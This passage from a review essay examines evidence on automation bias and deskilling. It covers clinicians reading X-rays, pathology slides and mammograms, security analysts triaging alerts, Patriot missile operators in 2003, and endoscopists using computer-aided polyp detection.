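- the same wrong advice labelled as coming from a colleague

Comparing the two wrong-advice arms would show whether the AI label adds to the harm. Comparing each of them with the arm without advice would show how harmful wrong advice is from either source. The right-advice arms would show whether a label that makes physicians follow wrong advice more often also makes them follow right advice more often.

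Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran four of these five conditions. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, which was wrong for two of the eight cases. The researchers attributed it to an AI called CHEST-AI in half of the experiment and to an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson, in the other half. They said that both performed on a par with experts.

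Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference to their accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% rejected it both times. The other doctors were misled more often, with 42% giving the wrong diagnosis both times and 17% rejecting the advice both times.

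This supports the objection, with some reservations. Estimated accuracy was slightly higher when the advice was labelled as human, especially among the non-radiologists, so the AI label may have had a small effect. The web-based experiment also presented the two sources of advice in an artificially similar way. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case before they consult a colleague, and can then discuss it. Software often gives its advice first and for every case, and the same faulty program may repeat an error in every hospital that uses it. Wrong AI advice could therefore do more harm overall, even if it were no more persuasive in each case than a colleague's.

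The radiologists rated advice as worse when it carried the AI label, but they followed it about as often whether or not it had the label. The trust doctors express in AI, for instance in interviews, is therefore a weak guide to how they act on its advice.

Doctors can also give AI too little weight. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians invented cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician estimated the probability of infection, saw either the result of a dipstick urine test or the prediction of a hypothetical AI tool, and then estimated the probability again. The researchers told them that the test and the tool both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. A physician whose first estimate was 50% should therefore have raised it to about 67% after a positive result from either source, or lowered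 it to 25% after a negative one.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by 7.6 points less after an AI prediction. About a third of those with the AI tool barely changed their estimate in most cases, compared with 7% of those with the dipstick. Physicians with the AI tool gave too little weight to negative predictions in particular, and so prescribed more antibiotics than physicians who saw a negative dipstick result.

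In a later part of the experiment, physicians saw the AI prediction and the dipstick result together. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, but they changed their estimates as much as if the two results were independent. The same physicians could therefore give too little weight to an AI prediction on its own and count part of its evidence twice when it came with another test. Neither Huang's experiment nor Gaube's suggests that doctors defer to AI more than to other sources.

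### When patients' results contradict the AI

Doctors can sometimes learn from a patient's progress that a recommendation was wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, to test whether they do. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

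The classification was wrong in both experiments, because patients were equally likely to recover whichever label they had. The drug worked in the first experiment but had no effect in the second. At the end, physicians scored the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct score was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
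|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Correct effectiveness score | 50 | 0 |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Average score for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average score for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a useful drug from many patients because of a meaningless label. They treated about 10 fewer of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients than of the 30 "high sensitivity" ones, so about five fewer would have recovered. In the second, they judged that a useless drug had a substantial effect.

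In the second experiment, the average physician gave the drug to 11 "low sensitivity" patients and withheld it from 19. With groups this small, recovery rates often differ by 15 percentage points or more by chance. Chance would therefore have made the drug look helpful to some physicians but harmful to about as many, so it cannot explain an average score of 47.

The AI label explains only part of the mistake. Earlier research found that people often credit useless treatments when many patients recover by themselves, whether or not AI is involved. The difference between the two groups of patients, about 20 points in each experiment, is a better measure of the label's effect. Physicians who viewed AI more favourably, or who thought this system more reliable, did not follow the labels significantly more. Only the first experiment measured these attitudes.

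The experiments did not include a comparison group of physicians who received the same labels from a human expert, so they cannot show that physicians trusted the classification because it came from an AI. An earlier version with members of the public produced the same pattern, although it did not present the classification as AI-based. That result is also consistent with the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

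Vinas and colleagues also acknowledge that deference may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or the drug and did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and doctors normally work within established classifications. These are good reasons to follow the labels at first, but they explain the final scores less convincingly, since by then the physicians had seen 60 results that gave the classification no support.

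### Errors that the software makes by itself

Some studies examine how clinicians respond to mistakes that real software makes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, or 2.3%. The pathologists' final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of those 120 cases, but this overstates automation bias because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses, 0.2% of the total, changed from right to wrong to match the model.

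The pathologists and the software evidently had trouble with many of the same cases, but wrong advice still led the pathologists into some errors. They had been right without AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, and they lost at least 31% of those correct diagnoses when given wrong advice. The overall harm was small because the software was seldom wrong on a case that the pathologist would have got right.

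*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar balance in a study of ear images. Clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses, saw the software's recommendation each time and then gave a final answer. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. At most 13 of those 46 changes could have come from following wrong advice, because the software had agreed with the correct diagnosis in the other 33.

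In this study, rejecting good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. When the software disagreed with the clinicians, they accepted its recommendation 79.2% of the time, and 95.9% of the resulting diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, only 31.7% of their diagnoses were right. Professors of ear medicine accepted fewer recommendations than trainees did, but most of their final diagnoses after a rejection were also wrong.

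*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reported an automation bias rate of 7%, counting correct initial assessments that participants changed because of wrong AI advice. AI generally improved their performance. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make their effects worse.

Access to good advice does not always help either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex vignettes. The median score was 76% for those with access to the LLM GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and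 colleagues in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion.

### From planted errors to real patients

Errors planted in experiments are usually far more common than real errors in practice. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used commercial software in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, but half of the brain scans they showed to nine radiologists contained at least one false alarm.

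| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 (30%) |
| Qazi and colleagues, flawed-advice arm | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Kim and colleagues | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Researchers plant errors in the AI's advice so that they can measure responses to wrong advice with a few dozen clinicians. If software is wrong in 1% of cases, they would otherwise need about 10,000 readings to observe 100 such responses. These studies estimate how people behave when the advice is wrong, but they don't measure how often it will be wrong.

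The harm to patients depends on how often the software is wrong and how much readers' accuracy falls when it is. If 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and the software misses a tenth of those cancers, it misses 0.6 per 1,000 women. If readers' sensitivity for the missed cancers then falls from 71% to 39%, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues, they will overlook about 0.19 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one more for roughly every 5,200 women screened. That is a serious loss for the women affected, but the effect on the whole programme is much smaller than the fall in sensitivity suggests.

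Even this calculation assumes that clinicians respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, but they may be more likely to miss rare ones. A radiologist who sees 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases has many chances to become suspicious, whereas one who sees a wrong suggestion every few weeks may have stopped looking for them. However, participants in an experiment know that their answers will not harm patients, and may check less carefully than they would at work. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to recognise than the ones real software makes. An experiment with a high error rate could therefore overstate or understate how often clinicians accept wrong advice in practice.

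Researchers cannot ethically plant dangerous errors in real patients' care, so evidence from live practice mostly concerns overall results. Those results could be poor with older mammography software. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites a population-scale study in which a standard measure of accuracy was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. The measure is the probability that readers rate a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without cancer.

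Newer software had better results in a large trial. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Cancers found between screening rounds are especially relevant because they include those that both the software and the radiologist missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, and the trial established that AI support was not materially worse on this measure. If radiologists had missed many more cancers because the software failed to flag them, this rate should have risen unless other gains offset the loss. But the trial totals combine cases in which the software helped radiologists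 with cases in which it misled them, so they cannot show how often radiologists made errors by following it.

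## Reliance on automated tools in cybersecurity, screening and defence

Security analysts, like clinicians, can follow wrong advice from automated tools. But analysts often see less of the evidence that could correct it, because software in a security operations centre (SOC) may decide which alerts reach them. Evidence on how analysts respond is weaker than in medicine, because much of it comes from surveys, interviews and studies that did not deliberately give participants wrong advice.

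### How a SOC comes to rely on automation

A security operations centre (SOC) usually starts with more alerts than its analysts can investigate. It buys software to rank them, and the analysts work down from the top. Since nobody reaches the bottom, it seems reasonable to let the software close the lowest-scoring alerts. The organisation can then monitor more computers and accounts without hiring more analysts. After a few years, the team is far too small to do the work without the software. Triage is also often a junior analyst's first job, so automating it changes how new analysts learn.

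Security operation centres (SOCs) need automation to handle a growing number of alerts, but automation can add to that growth. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) note in *Humans and Automation* that SOCs receive more alerts as they add automated tools. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), they connect the volume of alerts with the use of automated decision aids.

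A security team has an obvious reason to depend on software that ranks alerts well. Suppose a security operations centre receives 30,000 alerts a month, 30 of them from real attacks, and its analysts can investigate about 630. If they chose alerts at random, they would expect to investigate fewer than one real attack a month. Good ranking software might put 27 of the 30 in front of them. Simple severity rules would also do better than random choice.

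Analysts do not have time to repeat much of the software's work. In the Prophet Security survey, the median thorough investigation took about 45 minutes. The vendor D3 Security advertises that its product investigates every alert in under two minutes, and even slower software would be much faster than a person.

### Why a wrongly closed alert leaves no trace

An analyst who receives a false alarm from software spends time on it, records it as false and may ask an engineer to adjust the rule that produced it. But if the software wrongly closes an alert, the record looks the same as thousands of correct ones, so nobody has a reason to open it. If the team later uses past verdicts to train or adjust the software, the mistake may even serve as an example of a correct decision.

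A user's report or visible damage may eventually reveal the attack, but by then the team may have deleted the records that would show what happened. Attackers can also make their activity look routine.

Teams therefore feel the effects of false alarms more directly than those of misses, which may lead them to choose a setting that closes too many alerts. The table's example of a SOC with 30,000 alerts a month compares two settings of the same software.

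| | Cautious setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts passed to analysts | 3,029 | 627 |
| False alarms among them | 3,000 | 600 |
| Real attacks among them | 29 | 27 |
| Alerts closed by the software | 26,971 | 29,373 |
| Real attacks among those | 1 | 3 |

The strict setting reduces false alarms by 80%, which the analysts notice immediately. It also triples the number of missed attacks, but the team sees only that it found 27 attacks instead of 29. The number of attacks varies from month to month, so this drop would not look unusual.

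If analysts rechecked a random sample of 300 alerts closed under the strict setting, the sample would have about a 3% chance of including any of the three real attacks. At 45 minutes each, the checks would take 225 hours. Concentrating on doubtful alerts might work better, but only if analysts could identify them from the software's scores or other information.

The same trade-off appears in Tilbury and Flowerday's recommendations. In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, they recommend tools that keep false alarms low, but also insist that SOCs must not miss attacks. In their other review, they criticise tools designed to miss no alerts, because these produce too many. Both concerns are sensible, but a stricter setting cannot satisfy both. To reduce false alarms without missing more attacks, a SOC needs software that distinguishes attacks from normal activity more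 accurately.

### What security staff report about automation

Tilbury and Flowerday write that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts, and they link this to a growing risk of automation bias and complacency. However, an analyst who ignores an automated alert is not following the software's advice. The analyst may have stopped trusting it after too many false alarms, or may not have time to respond. These self-reports show that alerts go unanswered, but not that automation bias is the cause.

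Tilbury and Flowerday recommend matching trust in each tool to its performance. They would give software more autonomy over well-defined tasks and less severe threats, and leave ambiguous cases to analysts. This division of work is plausible, but it comes from a literature review, not a trial comparing different divisions. It also requires the software, or someone else, to recognise an ambiguous case before an analyst sees it.

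Their review of automation bias covered 48 articles and described the field as dominated by technical approaches. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations*, another review, by Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, analysed 189 papers on AI in security operations centres and found that 65% focused on detection. Better detection helps analysts, but testing the software alone cannot show how analysts respond when the software is wrong.

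Two other studies record opinions about how people and software should share the work. Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts for *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*. The analysts preferred fully human or fully automated handling and had little desire for anything in between. Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts, most of them in senior management. The experts assigned tasks to AI, people or both according to the skills they thought each had.

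If the survey reflects how analysts work, its findings are a problem for SOCs that expect analysts to check software's recommendations, because that is one of the arrangements in between. But preferences are weak evidence of behaviour. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet followed it about as often as when they thought it came from a person.

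Records of what analysts asked an LLM are better evidence of how they use it. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) describes a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire, where 45 analysts in security operations centres in Ireland and Canada asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions. Most concerned everyday work with little at stake, such as making sense of technical data, rewording text or examining malicious code.

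Analysts asked an average of only about 67 questions each, or one or two a week. They seem to have used the LLM as an occasional reference rather than a substitute for their own investigations. Analysts may rely more on newer models, particularly when a SOC builds them into its alert system. The number and type of questions also do not show how often analysts acted on a wrong answer.

### Security students with and without an LLM

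Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, compared 11 master's students who worked without AI with 10 who could use any LLM. All had a background in cybersecurity. They completed two easy, two medium and two hard tasks on topics such as phishing emails, passwords, suspicious logins and ways to limit an attack. The researchers called the sessions exploratory focus groups and did not describe assigning students at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

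Students with an LLM generally did better on the easy and medium tasks. The difference was clearest for a harmless message that many students without one mistook for phishing. The table also includes part of a hard task, in which students matched each defence to a threat, and an open question about preventing phishing.

| Result | Without an LLM | With an LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the harmless message | 18% | 88% |
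| Matched decoy systems to long-running targeted intrusions | 54.5% | 100% |
| Matched automated response to attacks that flood a service with traffic | 45.5% | 50% |
| Suggested training and awareness to prevent phishing | 27% | 70% |

The LLM's largest reported benefit was therefore avoiding a false alarm. That could save a SOC a lot of work, but one message is weak evidence of how reliably people with an LLM can dismiss harmless activity.

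On another hard question, the right answer was threat intelligence sharing, in which organisations exchange information about attacks. Several students with an LLM chose automated response or decoy systems instead. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that the LLM's guidance was less helpful on this question. They also warn that fluent answers can hide a lack of understanding.

The students may have followed wrong suggestions, but the experiment cannot confirm this. The researchers did not plant errors or report what the LLMs had advised on that question. Students could also work without an LLM, and some did on several of the harder tasks. A wrong answer might therefore have come from the LLM, from a student who misunderstood it or from a student working alone. The researchers acknowledge that future studies should also test an LLM by itself, which would help to separate these possibilities.

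Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent, which is a reason to treat the exact scores cautiously. The 88% cannot come from ten answers, so either some students skipped the question or the figure is wrong. The text gives 64% as the lowest score on the phishing questions without an LLM, but soon afterwards reports the 18%. It also says that students with an LLM often matched redundancy (spare systems and copies) to the wrong threats, but the chart shows all of them matching it to ransomware, which the researchers consider a suitable choice.

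LLMs may also have made students' answers more alike in the matching task. Everyone with an LLM chose the same threat for two of the four defences, and the group split evenly between the same two threats for each of the others. Students without an LLM gave more varied answers. In the open questions, some of them also suggested specific measures that the other group didn't mention, such as logging in with a fingerprint. Agreement is useful when the answer is right, but if colleagues ask similar LLMs, a second opinion may repeat the first one's mistake.

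The researchers measured resilience with a questionnaire about how well people recover from stress, and concluded that LLMs help resilient people more. Resilience correlated with overall accuracy at 0.86 in the LLM group and 0.49 in the other. With groups of 10 and 11, however, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The correlation in the LLM group was also weak on hard tasks, where resistance to bad advice might matter most.

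### Evidence on accepting wrong suggestions

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people without security expertise classified phishing messages and network intrusions more accurately with an LLM's help. Definite answers from the LLM could improve accuracy, but they amplified users' errors when the LLM was wrong. This resembles the pattern in medicine, although professional analysts might recognise errors that non-experts miss.

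The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants on an AI-assisted annotation task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI when this took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes toward AI also corrected fewer errors. In the experiment by Vinas and colleagues, however, physicians' attitudes toward AI made no significant difference.

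If analysts behave similarly, the way a security operations centre (SOC) arranges its work could encourage them to accept the software's verdicts. An analyst might need only one click to agree that an alert is harmless, but most of an hour to show that it is not. The analyst would then have a reason to agree even without trusting the software much. This is an inference, because the annotation experiment did not test security staff.

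### The Dropzone study

The best evidence of benefit in this section comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). It compared analysts doing simulated investigations with and without Dropzone AI, a product that investigates alerts. The researchers randomly assigned 148 participants with varying experience to the groups, according to IT Brief New Zealand. They scored the participants' work against model answers written by experts.

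Participants investigated two scenarios. In one, 97% of those with Dropzone reached the correct conclusion, compared with 68% of those without it. In the other, the figures were 85% and 63%. Those with Dropzone also finished 45–61% faster. The alliance describes the improvement in accuracy as 22–29%, but these are percentage points.

Dropzone has a commercial interest in these results. Dropzone AI calls the study independent, but the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) press release presents the report as a joint publication with the company. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the alliance's own researchers analysed the data and that Dropzone, a corporate member supporting the project, did not influence the findings. Random assignment makes it less likely that the better analysts ended up in the Dropzone group, but the chosen scenarios may still have suited the product.

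It is unclear whether the AI was ever wrong in the test. If its conclusions were right in both scenarios, the remaining errors came from analysts who rejected or misunderstood good advice. If it was sometimes wrong, some of those errors may have come from following it. The comparison shows that access to the product helped on these cases, but it cannot measure automation bias.

The scenarios also came from a late stage in the SOC's work. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report's focus on "escalated alert investigations where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". Participants were thus working on alerts that had already reached a person, so the results do not show how many alerts about real attacks an automated system would close before that stage. Although 148 people is a respectable sample, two scenarios are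 very few, as two patients would be in a test of a diagnostic program.

### Why baggage screening is easier to test

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons and explosives, and some use software that marks suspicious areas. When they can see the whole image and search the unmarked parts, their work is more like reading mammograms than triaging alerts. But real bombs are far rarer in bags than cancers are in mammograms, so a screener might never see one in an entire career.

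Airports can measure misses despite this rarity by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and recording whether screeners respond. If an airport did this with and without detection software, and included fake weapons that the software failed to mark, it could test for errors of omission. The mammography experiments suggest that screeners might miss more unmarked items when they expect the software to help, but this is only an analogy, because screeners decide within seconds, receive different training and know that some of the threats they see are tests.

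A security operations centre (SOC) can test its alert-handling software by staging an attack and following the resulting alerts through the system. Because the team knows which alerts came from the attack, it can tell whether the software wrongly closed any of them. The test shows only whether the SOC would catch similar attacks.

### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied reliance on AI in a national security setting through an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. Participants did an identification task with a decision aid that the researchers described as either human or AI, and as either highly competent or less competent.

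People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate their ability. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and how the aid's competence was described also affected the results.

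The pattern suggests that a little familiarity with AI may be riskier than none. But the experiment compared people who already had different levels of knowledge, so it does not show that teaching someone about AI would first make them too trusting and that further teaching would correct this. The participants were also members of the public, who may respond differently from officers with training, responsibility for the outcome and access to other information.

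### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy aircraft, killing the Tornado's crew of two and the Navy pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance and published a summary of its classified report.

The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar in one shooting, and as a ballistic missile in the other. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery, believing it to be an enemy missile system. Fox News reported that the battery had first mistakenly tracked the aircraft.

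The Patriot operated largely automatically, and the board found that training had taught operators to trust its software. The board considered this design necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles.

The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot batteries in the area could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to cause two shootings. Operators could therefore have been wrong to trust the system with every decision to fire, even after long experience of it being right.

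Excessive trust was one of several problems. The electronic system meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Communications between air defence systems were also inadequate, so a battery could be, in the board's words, "very much alone". The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

Its summary does not use the term automation bias, but *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army and Navy air defence among its case studies of the problem. Attributing the deaths mainly to automation bias would require knowing what the operators could see, how long they had to decide and whether they had reason to doubt the classification. An operator who distrusted the software but had no other way to identify the aircraft would have had to risk either shooting at a friendly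 crew or letting a missile through.

Automation also had benefits in the same campaign. Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and no missile caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, repairing the identification system and improving the information that batteries received. Without these fixes to identification and information, operators would have had more control over the decision to fire but little more evidence to base it on.

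## Loss of skill in experienced practitioners

A doctor who has used computer-aided detection (CADe) for some months may find fewer adenomas on a day without it than they did before they ever had it. There are three possible reasons:

- **Lost ability.** The doctor searches as carefully as before but no longer recognises a flat, pale growth.
- **Less effort.** The doctor could still find the growth but searches less carefully, having got used to the software catching what they miss.
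- **Different patients or workload.** The doctor may be seeing younger patients, who have fewer adenomas, or may have less time for each one.

Only lost ability is deskilling in the strict sense. The three reasons predict different results elsewhere, although more than one may apply at once.

| | Lost ability | Less effort without the software | Different patients or workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on days with the software | May get worse | Hold up | Get worse too |
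| Score on a test with recorded videos, if the doctor tries hard | Falls | Holds up | Holds up |
| Results after the software is gone for good | Recover slowly, with practice | Recover quickly | Do not change |
| Results of colleagues who never had the software | Hold up | Hold up | Get worse too |

### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their experience averaged 27.6 years. The equipment turned CADe on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months or so before CADe arrived with those from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after CADe arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to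 it.

Before CADe, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of 28.4%. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for the patients' sex, age group and symptoms, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before.

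The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to turn into cancer, found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before CADe to 0.063 after. This is only partly reassuring, because doctors found only about 49 advanced adenomas in the first period and 41 in the second. With so few, the true rate could have fallen or risen by almost half. Doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after.

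The fall also varied greatly between centres. The later figures below are each centre's totals minus its earlier results, and the changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Centre | ADR before CADe | Unaided ADR after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
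| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Centres 1 and 3 had the highest rates at first and account for about four-fifths of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be *regression to the mean*. A centre that does unusually well for three months has probably been a little lucky, so its next result will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. The same effect should have raised rates at the two centres that started low, but neither improved. Regression to the mean can help explain why rates fell more at some centres than at others, but it is a poor explanation for a fall at all four.

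A few doctors may have had a large effect on the result. The ADR of the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. That of the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Most of the doctors had performed too few of these colonoscopies to be assessed individually.

### Why the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas

The mix of patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed appointments for people on the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second (648 without CADe and 734 with it). People who had been waiting may have had less urgent symptoms and fewer adenomas. The researchers could not check this fully, because they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 35% of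 cases before CADe was introduced and 40% after.

Some of the known changes should have raised the ADR. The later group included more men, for example, who have more adenomas than women. But the later patients were also slightly younger, and the adjustment for age only separated those under 60 from everyone else, so it would treat a 35-year-old and a 59-year-old the same. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably still affected the result after adjustment. Sánchez adds that the season could have affected it too.

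The results with CADe also suggest that the patients had changed. Doctors using it found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same product increased the ADR by about a fifth. With the same increase here and no other changes, the aided ADR would have been about 34%. Something therefore seems to have lowered detection on days with CADe as well. Different patients or a less careful search on all days could explain this, but reduced effort only when CADe was off could not. This inference depends on the estimate of a fifth, which may be too high because CADe has often helped less in routine practice than in trials.

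It is unclear whether the doctors were busier. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the extra ones may have replaced screening procedures. Zhou points out that the study had no data on *withdrawal time*, which is how long the doctor spends pulling the camera back through the bowel. A shorter withdrawal time would have suggested that doctors were rushing or taking less care.

Lost ability is the least likely of the three explanations. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the data include an average of only about 39 aided ones per doctor, though the researchers left some out. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to dismiss the idea that the doctors' performance was drifting anyway, but it applies equally to deskilling caused by CADe.

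They explain the result mostly in terms of effort. They suggest that people who over-rely on such systems become less motivated and less focused when they work without them, and they cite the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in support. In UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, Shazia Siddique of the University of Pennsylvania also interprets the result as a drop in vigilance once the AI is off. By contrast, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for *Nature*, presents the study as showing "how quickly AI tools can erode human abilities", although the study does not show that the doctors had lost any ability.

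### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unaided detection. From 2021 to 2023, one Japanese centre had CADe in half of its colonoscopy rooms, and the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to the same number examined without it. They then kept a running total of how far the doctors' results were above or below the expected level, which can reveal a gradual change.

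Doctors whose adenoma detection rate was at least 25% before computer-aided detection was introduced improved over time in the rooms without it. Those who started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

Like the Polish doctors, these doctors alternated between aided and unaided work, so the two results conflict directly. But doctors can improve considerably with three years of practice, which could hide a modest loss of skill caused by CADe. The Polish study covered a much shorter period, so its result is less likely to be skewed by such improvement but more likely to be skewed by a sudden change in patients.

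In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that, in the Japanese data, doctors working without CADe found significantly more large adenomas, high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) and invasive cancers. They suggest that CADe may distract doctors from dangerous growths by drawing their attention to trivial ones. If so, the ADR could rise while colonoscopy became less effective at preventing cancer, because the ADR counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one.

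In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura's group gives the rate of high-grade adenomas as 4.6% without CADe and 3.0% with it, based on counts of 79 and 72. With 2,356 patients in each group, those counts would give rates of about 3.4% and 3.1%, which are nearly the same. The reported percentages make sense if they are shares of all the growths found, because the extra small growths found with CADe would then lower the high-grade share. The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, with 31 found without CADe and 16 with it, although these numbers are small.

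The researchers argue that CADe is unlikely to have affected the detection of these cancers, which averaged about 2 cm in diameter. They attribute the difference to patient characteristics that still differed after matching. If they are right, other comparisons between the two patient groups are also less reliable. The finding that unaided detection did not decline over time depends less on the matching.

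### A Norwegian trial that removed the software

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt to repeat the Polish study. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial.

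The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, rather than the ADR. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before CADe, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The fall from the first period to the last was not significant (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval excludes the Polish odds ratio of 0.69, so a lasting fall that large is unlikely for these doctors. Between the first and last periods, the rate fell for three of the six and rose for the other three. The less experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either.

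Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors performed unaided colonoscopies while they were still using CADe on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that deskilling may be temporary and end once CADe is gone. Reduced effort would explain a temporary effect better than lost ability would, because doctors who know they will no longer have CADe have a reason to search carefully again. But the experienced doctors' final colonoscopies took place on average about four months after those with CADe, so practice could also have restored some lost ability.

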